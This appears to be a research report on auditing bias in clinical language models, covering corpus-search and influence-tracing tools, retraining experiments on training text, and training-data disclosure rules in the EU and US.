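They made a second estimate from documents that contain the abbreviation with or without the full phrase, and kept the larger estimate. For AVSS, this gave 12 documents in Dolma and none in C4 or RedPajama. They then asked each model to complete a sentence explaining the abbreviation. Every model failed except Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training text is secret.

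AVSS is one of 100 abbreviations in MedLingo, a test built from a Boston hospital's discharge notes. OLMo got 54% of them right, the largest Llama model 71% and Claude 96%. How often doctors use an abbreviation is only weakly correlated with how often it appears online (a correlation of 0.15).

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma (estimate) | Uses in hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
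| ppx | prophylaxis | 594 | 20,231 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

On a larger test of 5,887 excerpts from clinical notes, models did better on meanings that appear in more documents, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.72. But counts from a model's own training corpus predicted its accuracy no better than counts from the other corpora. Flan T5's accuracy correlated at 0.64 with counts in C4, its own corpus, and at 0.65 with counts in Dolma. The counts seem to measure how common a term is online. This is encouraging for auditors who have to use a proxy corpus, at least for vocabulary, but the correlations are weak evidence that a particular model learned from any particular documents.

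Models trained on the same text can also give different answers. "AMA" can stand for "advanced maternal age", and the team estimated that 844 documents use it that way. When this was the right meaning, the two smaller Llama models never gave it, the 33-billion-parameter model gave it 77% of the time, and the largest gave it 94% of the time. "AMA" also often stands for "against medical advice", so a model that picks the wrong meaning could describe an older pregnant woman as a patient who ignored her doctors. An auditor who searched the corpus would find the right meaning but not know whether a model had learned it.

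### False claims and leading questions

Jia and colleagues examined 12 disputed claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. For each claim, they looked for documents in which the two key terms appear within 200 characters of each other, then used GPT-4o to judge whether each document supported the claim. They also asked four general assistants about each claim, once with an open question ("Is there any evidence that...") and once with a leading question that assumed the claim was true.

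One of the claims was that chelation therapy, which removes metals from the body, treats cancer. In C4, about 24 documents supported this, or 19% of those that took a side. All four assistants rejected the claim when asked an open question. When asked a leading question, Flan T5 stated that chelation is used for cancer. Alpaca hinted that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence, although the team found no supporting documents in RedPajama.

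Across all 12 claims, leading questions raised the share of answers that supported the claim from 10% to 31%. The training text was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain an answer on its own.

According to the paper, models seem more likely to repeat a claim when a larger share of documents support it. The claims that fluoride causes cancer and that magnets relieve arthritis had the most support, and none of the three models with listed corpora generated a denial of either. Across the 12 claims, though, the correlation was only 0.28, and a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The correlation was −0.20 when calculated with the number of supporting documents instead of the share.

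GPT-4o also sorted Dolma's documents by type of website. Research publications were the largest source of medical shorthand, supplying a median of 33% of the documents for each MedLingo abbreviation. Some terms came mostly from other sources. For example, patient forums supplied 61% of the documents for "Abx" (antibiotics). The documents supporting false claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Filtering out commercial sites and blogs would remove many of these claims, but also much of the text that explains shorthand. Commercial sites supplied 48% of the documents for "inh" (inhalation).

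### Finding exact phrases with infini-gram

Jia and colleagues lost access to WIMBD's index of RedPajama during their study. Another search tool, infini-gram, finds exact word sequences of any length. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes indexes for Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

The method sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. Take the six-word corpus "no fever no cough no fever". Sorted alphabetically, the texts that start at each word are:

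1. cough no fever
2. fever
3. fever no cough no fever
4. no cough no fever
5. no fever
6. no fever no cough no fever

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other in the list. "No fever" begins entries 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. To find the first and last of these entries, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. For a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps. Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

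The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 21 terabytes for Dolma's 3 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index. Its software builds this type of index 18 times faster than the best earlier program and uses less than a third of the memory.

The counts are exact, but an exact phrase often poorly represents what an auditor wants to find. A search for the African American Language (AAL) sentence "she at home" also finds "is she at home?" and misses "she at the store". A false claim can be worded in hundreds of ways. An auditor would need to search for many versions and have people read a sample of the results.

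### Matching an answer with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, which Ai2 built on infini-gram, starts from a model's answer, so the user does not have to guess which phrases to search for. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to match by accident, which are those that are long or contain rare words. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
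3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a formula that rewards words shared with the question and answer, especially rare ones.

For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the system searches 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training data. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk. GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant to the answer in 63% of 98 conversations.

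Small changes in wording can make a source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed variable names. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each changed name broke the match. A model that paraphrases a medical article would presumably cause the same problem.

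OLMoTrace also finds few matches in the part of an answer that matters most in a clinical audit. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo 2's moral judgements and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision. The low share is unsurprising because decisions are short, but the same would apply to a diagnosis or a risk score.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. The match shows that the words were available during training, but the model may have learned the statement from a paraphrase or combined common words that happened to match.

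### Estimating which documents changed the answer

Influence estimates try to measure the effect itself. They predict how an answer would change if the developer trained the model again without a given document. For a document z and an answer q, the standard formula is

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is a text's gradient, the same list of weight adjustments that Elle compared between dialects. H is a matrix that describes how the model's errors respond to changes in the weights. The score is high if learning the document changes the weights in a way that also makes the answer more likely. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it.

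*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traced the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter model back to its training data, searching all 365 million passages of C4. The compressed gradients for those passages took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per gradient, storing one for each document in OLMo 2's training data would take about 750 terabytes.

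For 51.5% of the test facts, at least one of the ten passages with the highest influence scores stated the fact. For BM25, which uses no information about the model, the figure was 84.5%. The team then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. Passages chosen by influence raised the probability of the right answer about two and a half times as much as those chosen by BM25. The documents that state a fact most clearly are therefore often not the ones that affect the model most. OLMoTrace ranks its results with BM25, so its top document may have had very little effect on the model.

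The model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the highest-scoring training passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. A model could likewise guess a diagnosis from a patient's group without having been trained on any document that links the two.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. Only 7.1% of the top passages supported the wrong answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. Far more passages matched only part of the question or answer, so an auditor should not expect to find a document that states the biased conclusion.

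### How accurate influence estimates are in 2026

Two recent studies tested influence estimates on models whose training sources the researchers knew. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that support certain facts. For facts that a model learned only when trained on those sentences, they checked whether influence scores could identify the sentences. At best, 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the right set, while the best result for models trained on Wikipedia was 26%. Results for grammar ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the rule.

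The same experiment shows that a matching training document may not be the cause of a model's answer. The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. The team then removed the sentences that named both halves of each fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained a new model, which still got about 400 of those 660 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, and the multiple-choice format allowed some guessing, but for many facts the obvious sources were not necessary.

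In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so that it could have learned them only from the researchers' own documents. When each fact appeared in one document, a common method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK found less than 10%, and the share found by a stronger method fell from 70% to 45%.

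Tracing is difficult partly because the usual training objective multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At a probability of 0.99, only a hundredth of the gradient is left. When a model has learned a stereotype thoroughly, the documents it learned from might therefore have almost no gradient signal to trace. Removing this factor and scoring only the most influential tokens in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. These results come from fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that the correction works as well on a full pretraining corpus.

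A university laboratory has enough computing power to run such tests. The main comparison by Yu and colleagues took about 2,400 hours on a single graphics processor, and repeating all the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues would take about 730.

### Tracing a biased diagnosis

Suppose OLMo 2 suggests depression for a Black patient and anorexia for a White patient with the same symptoms, as some models did in the study by McCalla and colleagues. An auditor could run OLMoTrace on both answers and set aside the documents that match both, since they cannot explain the difference. The remaining matches might suggest phrases to look for, such as statements that anorexia mainly affects White girls. The auditor could then use infini-gram to count many wordings of these statements and of statements that contradict them, and read a sample of each.

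Influence scores would be most useful if the auditor subtracted each document's score for "anorexia" from its score for "depression". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked documents in a similar way, and for two of their four grammatical rules, the ranking worked only with this subtraction. The auditor could start with the post-training data, which makes up 1.7 million of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) has already applied influence estimates to the supervised part of this data, for OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters.

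A list of the top ten documents would be of little use if the bias came from millions of them. If a million documents contributed equally to a difference of 0.5 in log odds, each would account for 0.0000005, and removing any one would have no measurable effect. Comparing average scores for whole kinds of text, such as patient forums and medical journals, would be more useful. In the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, the relevant text usually had a higher average score than the rest, even where the top-ten lists were poor. But averages of single-document scores can miss the combined effects of documents, so an auditor would still have to retrain a model without the suspect text to confirm the cause.

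Nobody appears to have published a bias audit of a clinical model that uses any of these tools. The closest health study is *RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about the accuracy of pregnancy advice on TikTok. In an appendix, the team ran OLMoTrace on GPT-4o's answers and looked at which websites contained matches of ten or more words. The matches often came from health blogs, Wikipedia, news organisations and companies selling products, and seldom from the Mayo Clinic or the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. The team makes no causal claim, and because OLMoTrace searches OLMo's training data, the matches do not show that GPT-4o was trained on those pages.

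## Retraining models on different text to test the cause

Auditors can use counts, matching documents and influence scores to identify text that may have caused a bias, but they have to retrain the model to learn how it would have behaved without that text. For example, a corpus with little African American Language (AAL) may also contain little informal writing of any kind, and either shortage could make a model worse at predicting the dialect.

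To separate the two, a researcher would have to change only the amount of AAL in the training text and repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. The closest experiment in medicine so far changed the whole corpus.

### Nine models trained on three corpora

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) built a medical corpus called HC4 (Healthcare Comprehensive Commons Corpus) and compared it with two general web corpora, FineWeb and SlimPajama. They trained three small models on each corpus, one each in the style of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The nine models have 124 to 179 million parameters, and each was trained on 89 billion tokens.

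HC4 contains 35.7 million documents, nearly all of them scientific articles or abstracts. Clinical guidelines supply about 0.03% of the tokens. The team kept only English documents whose licences allow commercial use, and removed duplicates by comparing identifiers and then short sequences of words. A published table gives each source's share of the tokens and its number of documents before and after this step. The table has no counts of patient groups or dialects, and a corpus of journal articles presumably contains very little text in patients' own words. Some licences forbid redistribution, so outsiders can download only part of HC4.

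In the first bias test, which was not medical, the models completed the openings of Wikipedia sentences about named people, and a classifier rated the results as positive, neutral or negative. Models trained on FineWeb tended to be more positive than Wikipedia about every ethnic group. Those trained on HC4 were generally more neutral and showed no significant shift for men or women. The team suggests that HC4 may represent groups in a more balanced way, but a model trained on journal articles may just write neutral sentences about everyone.

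The second test concerned painkillers. The team took exam cases of patients in pain, cut each one off after the pain was mentioned, and added "She was prescribed" or "He was prescribed". They made versions that named one of seven ethnic groups and a version that named none. For each drug, they calculated

R = median over all cases of P(drug | group named) / P(drug | no group named)

A drug counts as over-prescribed to a group if R is significantly above 1 and under-prescribed if it is significantly below 1. The score is the number of over-prescribed drugs minus the number of under-prescribed ones, so with nine opioids it runs from −9 to 9. The team tested age and sex the same way. The table shows the opioid scores for three groups.

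| Corpus | Architecture | American Indian or Alaska Native | White | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 | GPT-2 | −3 | 4 | −2 |
| HC4 | Llama 3 | 9 | 3 | −4 |
| HC4 | Mistral | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| SlimPajama | GPT-2 | −1 | −7 | 3 |
| SlimPajama | Llama 3 | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| SlimPajama | Mistral | −5 | −1 | 5 |
| FineWeb | GPT-2 | −9 | −7 | 4 |
| FineWeb | Llama 3 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| FineWeb | Mistral | −3 | −1 | 1 |

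The result for elderly patients appears to depend on the corpus. All three HC4 models made opioids less likely for them, and none of the six web-trained models did. Medical articles often warn about opioids in old age, so the HC4 result may reflect medical knowledge rather than prejudice. But doctors are usually cautious with children too, and the HC4 models made opioids more likely for children, with scores of 3 to 5 against −4 to 2 for the other models.

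The result for American Indian and Alaska Native patients depends more on the architecture. With every corpus, the Llama models scored above zero and the GPT-2 models scored below zero. Maslenkova and colleagues conclude that HC4 models over-prescribe to this group, but only two of the three do. No corpus moved the gap between women and men in the same direction in all three architectures.

The scores are also easy to misread, because they compare each group with patients of no stated ethnicity, not with each other. The HC4 models showed no consistent difference between Black patients, for whom they scored 2, 7 and 1, and White patients, for whom they scored 4, 3 and 1. The scores for Black patients alone could be mistaken for evidence of over-prescription. The Llama model trained on HC4 scored above zero for all seven ethnic groups, so mentioning any ethnicity seems to make it more likely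 to name an opioid. The score also counts a tiny but consistent shift the same as a large one. The models are poor prescribers too. For a man with chest pain, one prescribed an antibiotic and another wrote "a prescription for a heart-lung transplant".

The team also trained a separate tokenizer for each corpus, using about a billion tokens from it. HC4's tokenizer probably splits drug names into fewer pieces than the others do. Since R compares two prompts given to the same model, much of this difference should cancel out, but any remaining effect would look like an effect of the corpus. A shared tokenizer would have avoided the problem. The team trained only one model for each combination, so they cannot say how much the scores would change in a second run. The three architectures serve as rough repeats, which makes the result for elderly patients the most trustworthy in the table. Even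 for that result, HC4 differs from the web corpora in so many ways that a developer would not know which text to change.

### Removing one source at a time

A finer test removes or adds a single source of training text. In a November 2026 study, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, a collection whose makers varied the training text and kept the other settings fixed. They measured how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% meaning no preference.

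Removing Reddit from Dolma, OLMo's corpus, brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both of the study's tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the overall score on one test by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

Many of these differences could be noise. The scores of the ten Pythia copies that differed only in their random numbers had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on the same test. If the DataDecide models vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.21 × √2, or about 1.7 points. The drop of 1.85 points would then be unremarkable, and the rise of 3.70 would be only suggestive, because it is one of many comparisons. Yahia and colleagues compared one model per recipe, so their results are better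 evidence that no simple choice of sources removes bias than that any particular source causes it.

### Changing only the pronouns

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues had tried a much narrower change three years earlier, in *Pythia* (2023). They took four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters back to the checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, or 7% of the total. They then repeated the rest of the training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried this over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

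In one test, the models had to choose between "him" and "her" for a person in a stereotyped occupation, such as a librarian. A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, and 0.5 means it does so half the time. The score fell in every retrained model, and in the largest it fell from above 0.5 to below it. The retrained models also chose stereotyped sentences less often on a second test, and their general ability to predict text declined very little.

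The experiment needed checkpoints because training each model from the beginning would have taken about 14 times as much computing. A checkpoint had to include the optimizer state, the running record that training uses to set the size of each adjustment to the weights. The experiment also needed the exact order of the data, because the retrained model was compared with the original. If the retrained model had seen different documents after the checkpoint, or the same ones in a different order, the researchers could not have attributed the change to the pronouns.

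The choice of edit has a weakness. The retraining text contained hardly any masculine pronouns across billions of tokens, so the models may have become more likely to predict "her" for everyone. A model that always answered "her" would score about 0.5 on a balanced test and look unbiased.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Rewriting History*, using early checkpoints of OLMo 2 at 1 and 7 billion parameters. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned occupations for which the model showed bias. In one run they changed pronouns to feminine for mostly male occupations, and in a separate run to masculine for mostly female ones. Their test gave the model a sentence with a pronoun and two occupations and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. Because the sentence already contained the pronoun, a general preference for "her" would not improve the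 model's answers. Bias fell with both pronoun changes and at both model sizes.

The same study tested how much co-occurrence counts explain. The researchers chose facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of a country, and replaced the recent documents that mentioned both halves of the fact. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It dropped to that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half. Those documents made up 17% to 44% of the text in that stretch of training. If medical associations form in the same way, documents that mention a disease and a group together cause only part of the association, and an auditor who counts only those documents will miss others that contribute to it.

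For each of a set of science questions, Nadkarni and colleagues also replaced the 1,000 documents ranked highest by BM25, the ranking formula in OLMoTrace. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. The documents BM25 finds can therefore have a large effect together, even if a single top-ranked document has little. Part of the fall may come from losing so much scientific text at once.

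### An experiment on dialect

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AAL and a clinical score. Elle names controlled training experiments as the next step. The perplexity score for disorganised speech would be a good place to start, because the Pythia model that performed best on it has only 1.4 billion parameters and a complete set of checkpoints.

Pythia's checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. A researcher could resume from the last one before the end of training and replace 20 million tokens of ordinary text, about 1% of what remains, with natural AAL such as transcribed conversation. Other copies would receive different replacements of the same length in the same places:

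- the same conversations, rewritten in standard English by people who speak both varieties
- the rewritten conversations with random spelling errors, in case any unusual text helps
- the original text, unchanged

The researcher would then score recordings of people without thought disorder, half of them AAL speakers and half standard English speakers, matched for age, sex, education and topic. None of them should appear in the added text. If D is the average log perplexity of the AAL speakers minus that of the standard English speakers, the effect of dialect is

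effect = D(copy trained on AAL) − D(copy trained on the standard English version)

If D were 0.25 in the first copy and 0.40 in the second, the added AAL would have reduced the gap by 0.15. The researcher would also have to score patients from both groups to check that the model still detected the illness.

The test would be more specific if it targeted individual constructions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", was among the strongest triggers of models' preference for standard English. The researcher could add AAL text with negative concord removed. If the gap then shrank for other constructions but not for negative concord, lack of exposure to particular forms would be a convincing explanation.

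Finding 20 million tokens of AAL conversation may be harder than paying for the computing. By Biderman and colleagues' figures, training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took 7,120 processor-hours on A100s, so repeating the last stretch would take about 50. Five runs of each of the four versions would take about 1,000 processor-hours, or five days on a machine with eight A100s. Repeating the last 7% of training instead would take about seven weeks on the same machine and require ten times as much AAL to keep its share at 1%.

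Repeat runs are necessary even though all the copies start from the same checkpoint. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they reran identical training on identical data, which they attribute to how the work is divided among processors. The researcher could get a first estimate of how much the dialect gap varies by chance by measuring it in existing models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, giving ten versions at each of five sizes.

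A positive result would show that more AAL can reduce the gap, but not that a shortage early in training created it. In OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, Yahia and colleagues found that the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining. If the dialect gap forms that early, researchers would have to change the text from the start of training to test the cause. Twenty complete training runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would take about 20,600 processor-hours, which is feasible for a well-equipped laboratory. However, a result at that size might not hold for a model ten times as large.

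### Whether post-training would undo the effect

The perplexity score uses a base model, so there is no post-training to undo the effect of adding AAL to the pretraining corpus. In a chatbot that suggests diagnoses, post-training might undo that effect by pushing the model towards standard English. Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer conversations towards standard English even when the user writes in AAL.

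Evidence from other biases suggests that much of what a model learns in pretraining survives fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo and Google's T5 each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 biases in judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. But the groups overlapped heavily. On a scale where 1 means complete separation, the models scored 0.10 when grouped by base and 0.03 when grouped by instruction data. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment does not show that their pretraining text was responsible.

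Yahia and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families. They disrupted each model's representation of the group named in a sentence, then restored it with internal states from the other version. This brought back the stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own states did. The strength of the preferences changed modestly. For stereotypes about professions, the preference became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

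None of these experiments involved dialect, and deliberately training an assistant on AAL might change more than ordinary instruction data does. OLMo's public post-training data would allow a direct test. A researcher could give the copy with added AAL and the control copy the same post-training, and measure the gap before and after.

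## Rules that require developers to describe training data

Researchers can run retraining experiments only on text they can read and edit, and the developers of the leading commercial models do not release their training text. Lawmakers have mostly let developers keep the corpus private but required them to describe it. An auditor who suspects that a model was trained on too little African American Language (AAL) would want to know how much the corpus contained, but none of the main European and American rules requires developers to publish that figure. American health regulators do ask about the make-up of clinical training data, such as patient records, but this data is separate from the web text used in pretraining.

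### The European summary

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The requirement covers both open and closed models and every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training. Developers fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

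The Commission's first stated purpose for the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Another is to let companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and guard against discrimination. The form is too coarse for that assessment. Developers choose among three size ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. BERT, Pythia and the first OLMo would all fall into it, although OLMo's corpus was about ten times the size of Pythia's and hundreds of times the size of BERT's.

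Developers do not have to give the exact mix of sources. They must describe the demographic characteristics of the whole corpus only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give. The Commission also asks for the geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics of crawled pages, but a developer can answer without numbers. Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024) had proposed estimated proportions, where feasible, for characteristics such as linguistic or regional diversity, but the final form has no field for them.

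It also leaves out most filtering. Developers must describe how they remove illegal content, but the Commission expressly excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". Those practices include the quality filters that can remove much of the AAL in a corpus.

The table compares two completed forms, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5.

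| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Languages | "Multilingual, with strong English coverage" | More than 1,000 |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Named datasets, with links |
| Main websites crawled | Kinds of site, no names | No list |
| Share of any dialect or population | None given | None given |

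"Strong English coverage" could describe a corpus with a lot of AAL or with none. OpenAI used the same sentence for GPT-5.2 and later for GPT-5.5, so the wording also doesn't show whether the data mix changed between models.

Common Crawl is a public archive of the web published in dated releases, and OpenAI does not say which releases it used. The Commission also asks large developers to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, measured by amount of content. OpenAI mentions only categories, such as patent repositories and government resources. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled.

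Domain names and release dates would help an auditor somewhat. The auditor could download the same pages and look for AAL in them, but would not know which pages were left after filtering.

The Apertus summary is far more useful, because an auditor can follow its links to the text. One of its English sources is DCLM-Edu, a web collection selected for educational value. Documents labelled AAL are especially rare in FineWeb-Edu, a collection selected on similar grounds. The Apertus summary therefore gives an auditor a reason to suspect a shortage of AAL in the model's training data and a way to check, while the GPT-6 Astra summary gives neither.

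### Compliance with the European rule

Developers were slow to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries in January 2026, including a Microsoft document that was not labelled as one. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list by some of the same researchers, now has 80 summaries, with at least one from each of those six companies. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers found none.

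The researchers grade each summary on up to 242 points. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the summary for Apertus 1.5 received a B+ and an A+. The grades reflect how well a developer completed the form. The researchers count optional fields as compulsory, so a C does not prove that a developer broke the law. A high grade also does not mean that an auditor could study how a model treats a dialect. Bria AI, which makes image generators, received a B+ and an A for a summary of a model trained only on licensed data, and the Commission requires little detail about such data.

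The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) suggests dozens of improvements in its notes on OpenAI's previous generation, and one of them is to add the missing national, regional and demographic details. OpenAI could raise its grade considerably without supplying these details.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines may lead companies to publish the lists of domains that the form calls for, but are unlikely to get them to publish dialect counts, which are not part of the form.

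### California, health records and medical devices

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must give the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (a range will do), and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. They must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why, which could reveal more about filters than the European form does. But the law requires no breakdown by language, dialect or population, so a developer could comply fully without answering the auditor's question.

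The US health department adopted a rule in late 2023 that requires companies supplying predictive tools as part of certified electronic health records software to give the software's users 31 pieces of information about each tool. These include the criteria for including patients in the training data, how demographically representative the data are, and how relevant they are to the place where the tool will be used. Hospitals and clinics receive this information, but the public may not see it.

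For a model trained on patient records, an auditor could learn from this roughly what share of the patients were Black, but not how many spoke AAL, because health records list AAL speakers' preferred language as English. The rule also requires the company to cover only the characteristics that the tool uses as inputs, and a language model that reads free text may have no separate input for race. The rule was not written for web text, and a description of "representativeness" makes little sense for a corpus of patents and news articles.

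In December 2025, the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. A hospital should check whether they are still in effect before relying on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which excludes many tools that only advise doctors. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe the size, origin and demographic make-up of their training data when they apply to sell an AI device. If they started from a pretrained model, they should also identify the dataset used to pretrain it. This is the only one of the four sets of rules that connects a clinical product with its pretraining data. However, the guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can name a dataset without measuring the dialects in it. A manufacturer that builds on a closed model may not know what the dataset was. Applications are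 confidential, and the summaries that the FDA publishes are much shorter.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build and release their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The team made several questions harder, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), and the 2025 edition added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

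Developers that released their models' weights were not always open about their training data or other matters. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 on the transparency index. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet the AI Accountability Lab could not find European training-data summaries for four of its Granite models.

One question in the index is about the mix of languages in the training text, and another is about the mix of subject areas or sources. None is specifically about dialects or groups of people, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing how much AAL its training text contained.

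Disclosure of clinical training data is also poor. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025) reviewed 390 published studies of AI models intended to guide patient care. Of the 70 American studies, 31 (44%) did not give the ethnic composition of the training data, and 16 (23%) did not give its gender composition. Worldwide, 84% gave no ethnic composition. (The counts in the paper's table add up to 396 studies, not 390, but this hardly changes the percentages.)

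These figures concern patient data in journal articles, so they do not measure secrecy about AI in general, although they are sometimes used that way. The most common subjects were heart disease, neurology and breathing problems, and many of the models were probably not language models. Whether a study reported ethnic composition also does not show whether its data were balanced. As Keeling argued, a model fine-tuned on a hospital's balanced patient records can still inherit a bias from pretraining. An auditor of a fine-tuned language model would need information about both the patient records and the pretraining data, and often has neither.

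### The case against releasing a corpus

Copyright is the most immediate obstacle to open training data. The Pile included Books3, a collection of about 197,000 books that made up roughly an eighth of its text. The site that hosted Books3 took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Researchers who want to avoid legal trouble now use a version of the Pile without the copyrighted parts, as *Data Caricatures* did when it counted documents in African American Language.

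The team's count for the Pile therefore leaves out some of the text that Pythia learned from. The usual copyright-free version also omits film and YouTube subtitles, which contain a lot of dialogue and may have more AAL than the average web page. Novels can contain AAL dialogue too, but a dialect classifier would label most such books as standard English. Adding them back would therefore hardly change AAL's share of documents, though it might change its share of tokens. The missing text includes some conversation, which is the most relevant material for auditing the perplexity score for disorganised speech.

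Publishing a corpus also gives rights holders evidence for a lawsuit. In 2025, Anthropic settled a case brought by authors for $1.5 billion. A developer can avoid this risk by training only on text that it may legally share. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes several such English collections, including KL3M, which has 1.2 trillion tokens of mostly American government documents. Administrative prose presumably contains very little AAL, however. Training only on openly licensed text could make models easier to audit but worse at understanding dialect.

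Privacy is a more serious objection for medical text. People describe their illnesses on forums under their own names or under names that others can trace. If a developer publishes a copy of the forum, the posts stay available after their authors delete them. Hospital notes are more sensitive still. To use the Boston hospital notes that appear in several of the studies above, researchers have to complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share the data. Supporters of open training data could not sensibly ask hospitals to put such notes on the web.

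Developers also regard their choice of sources and filters as a trade secret. The Commission accepted this when it designed the European form, which protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to disclose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

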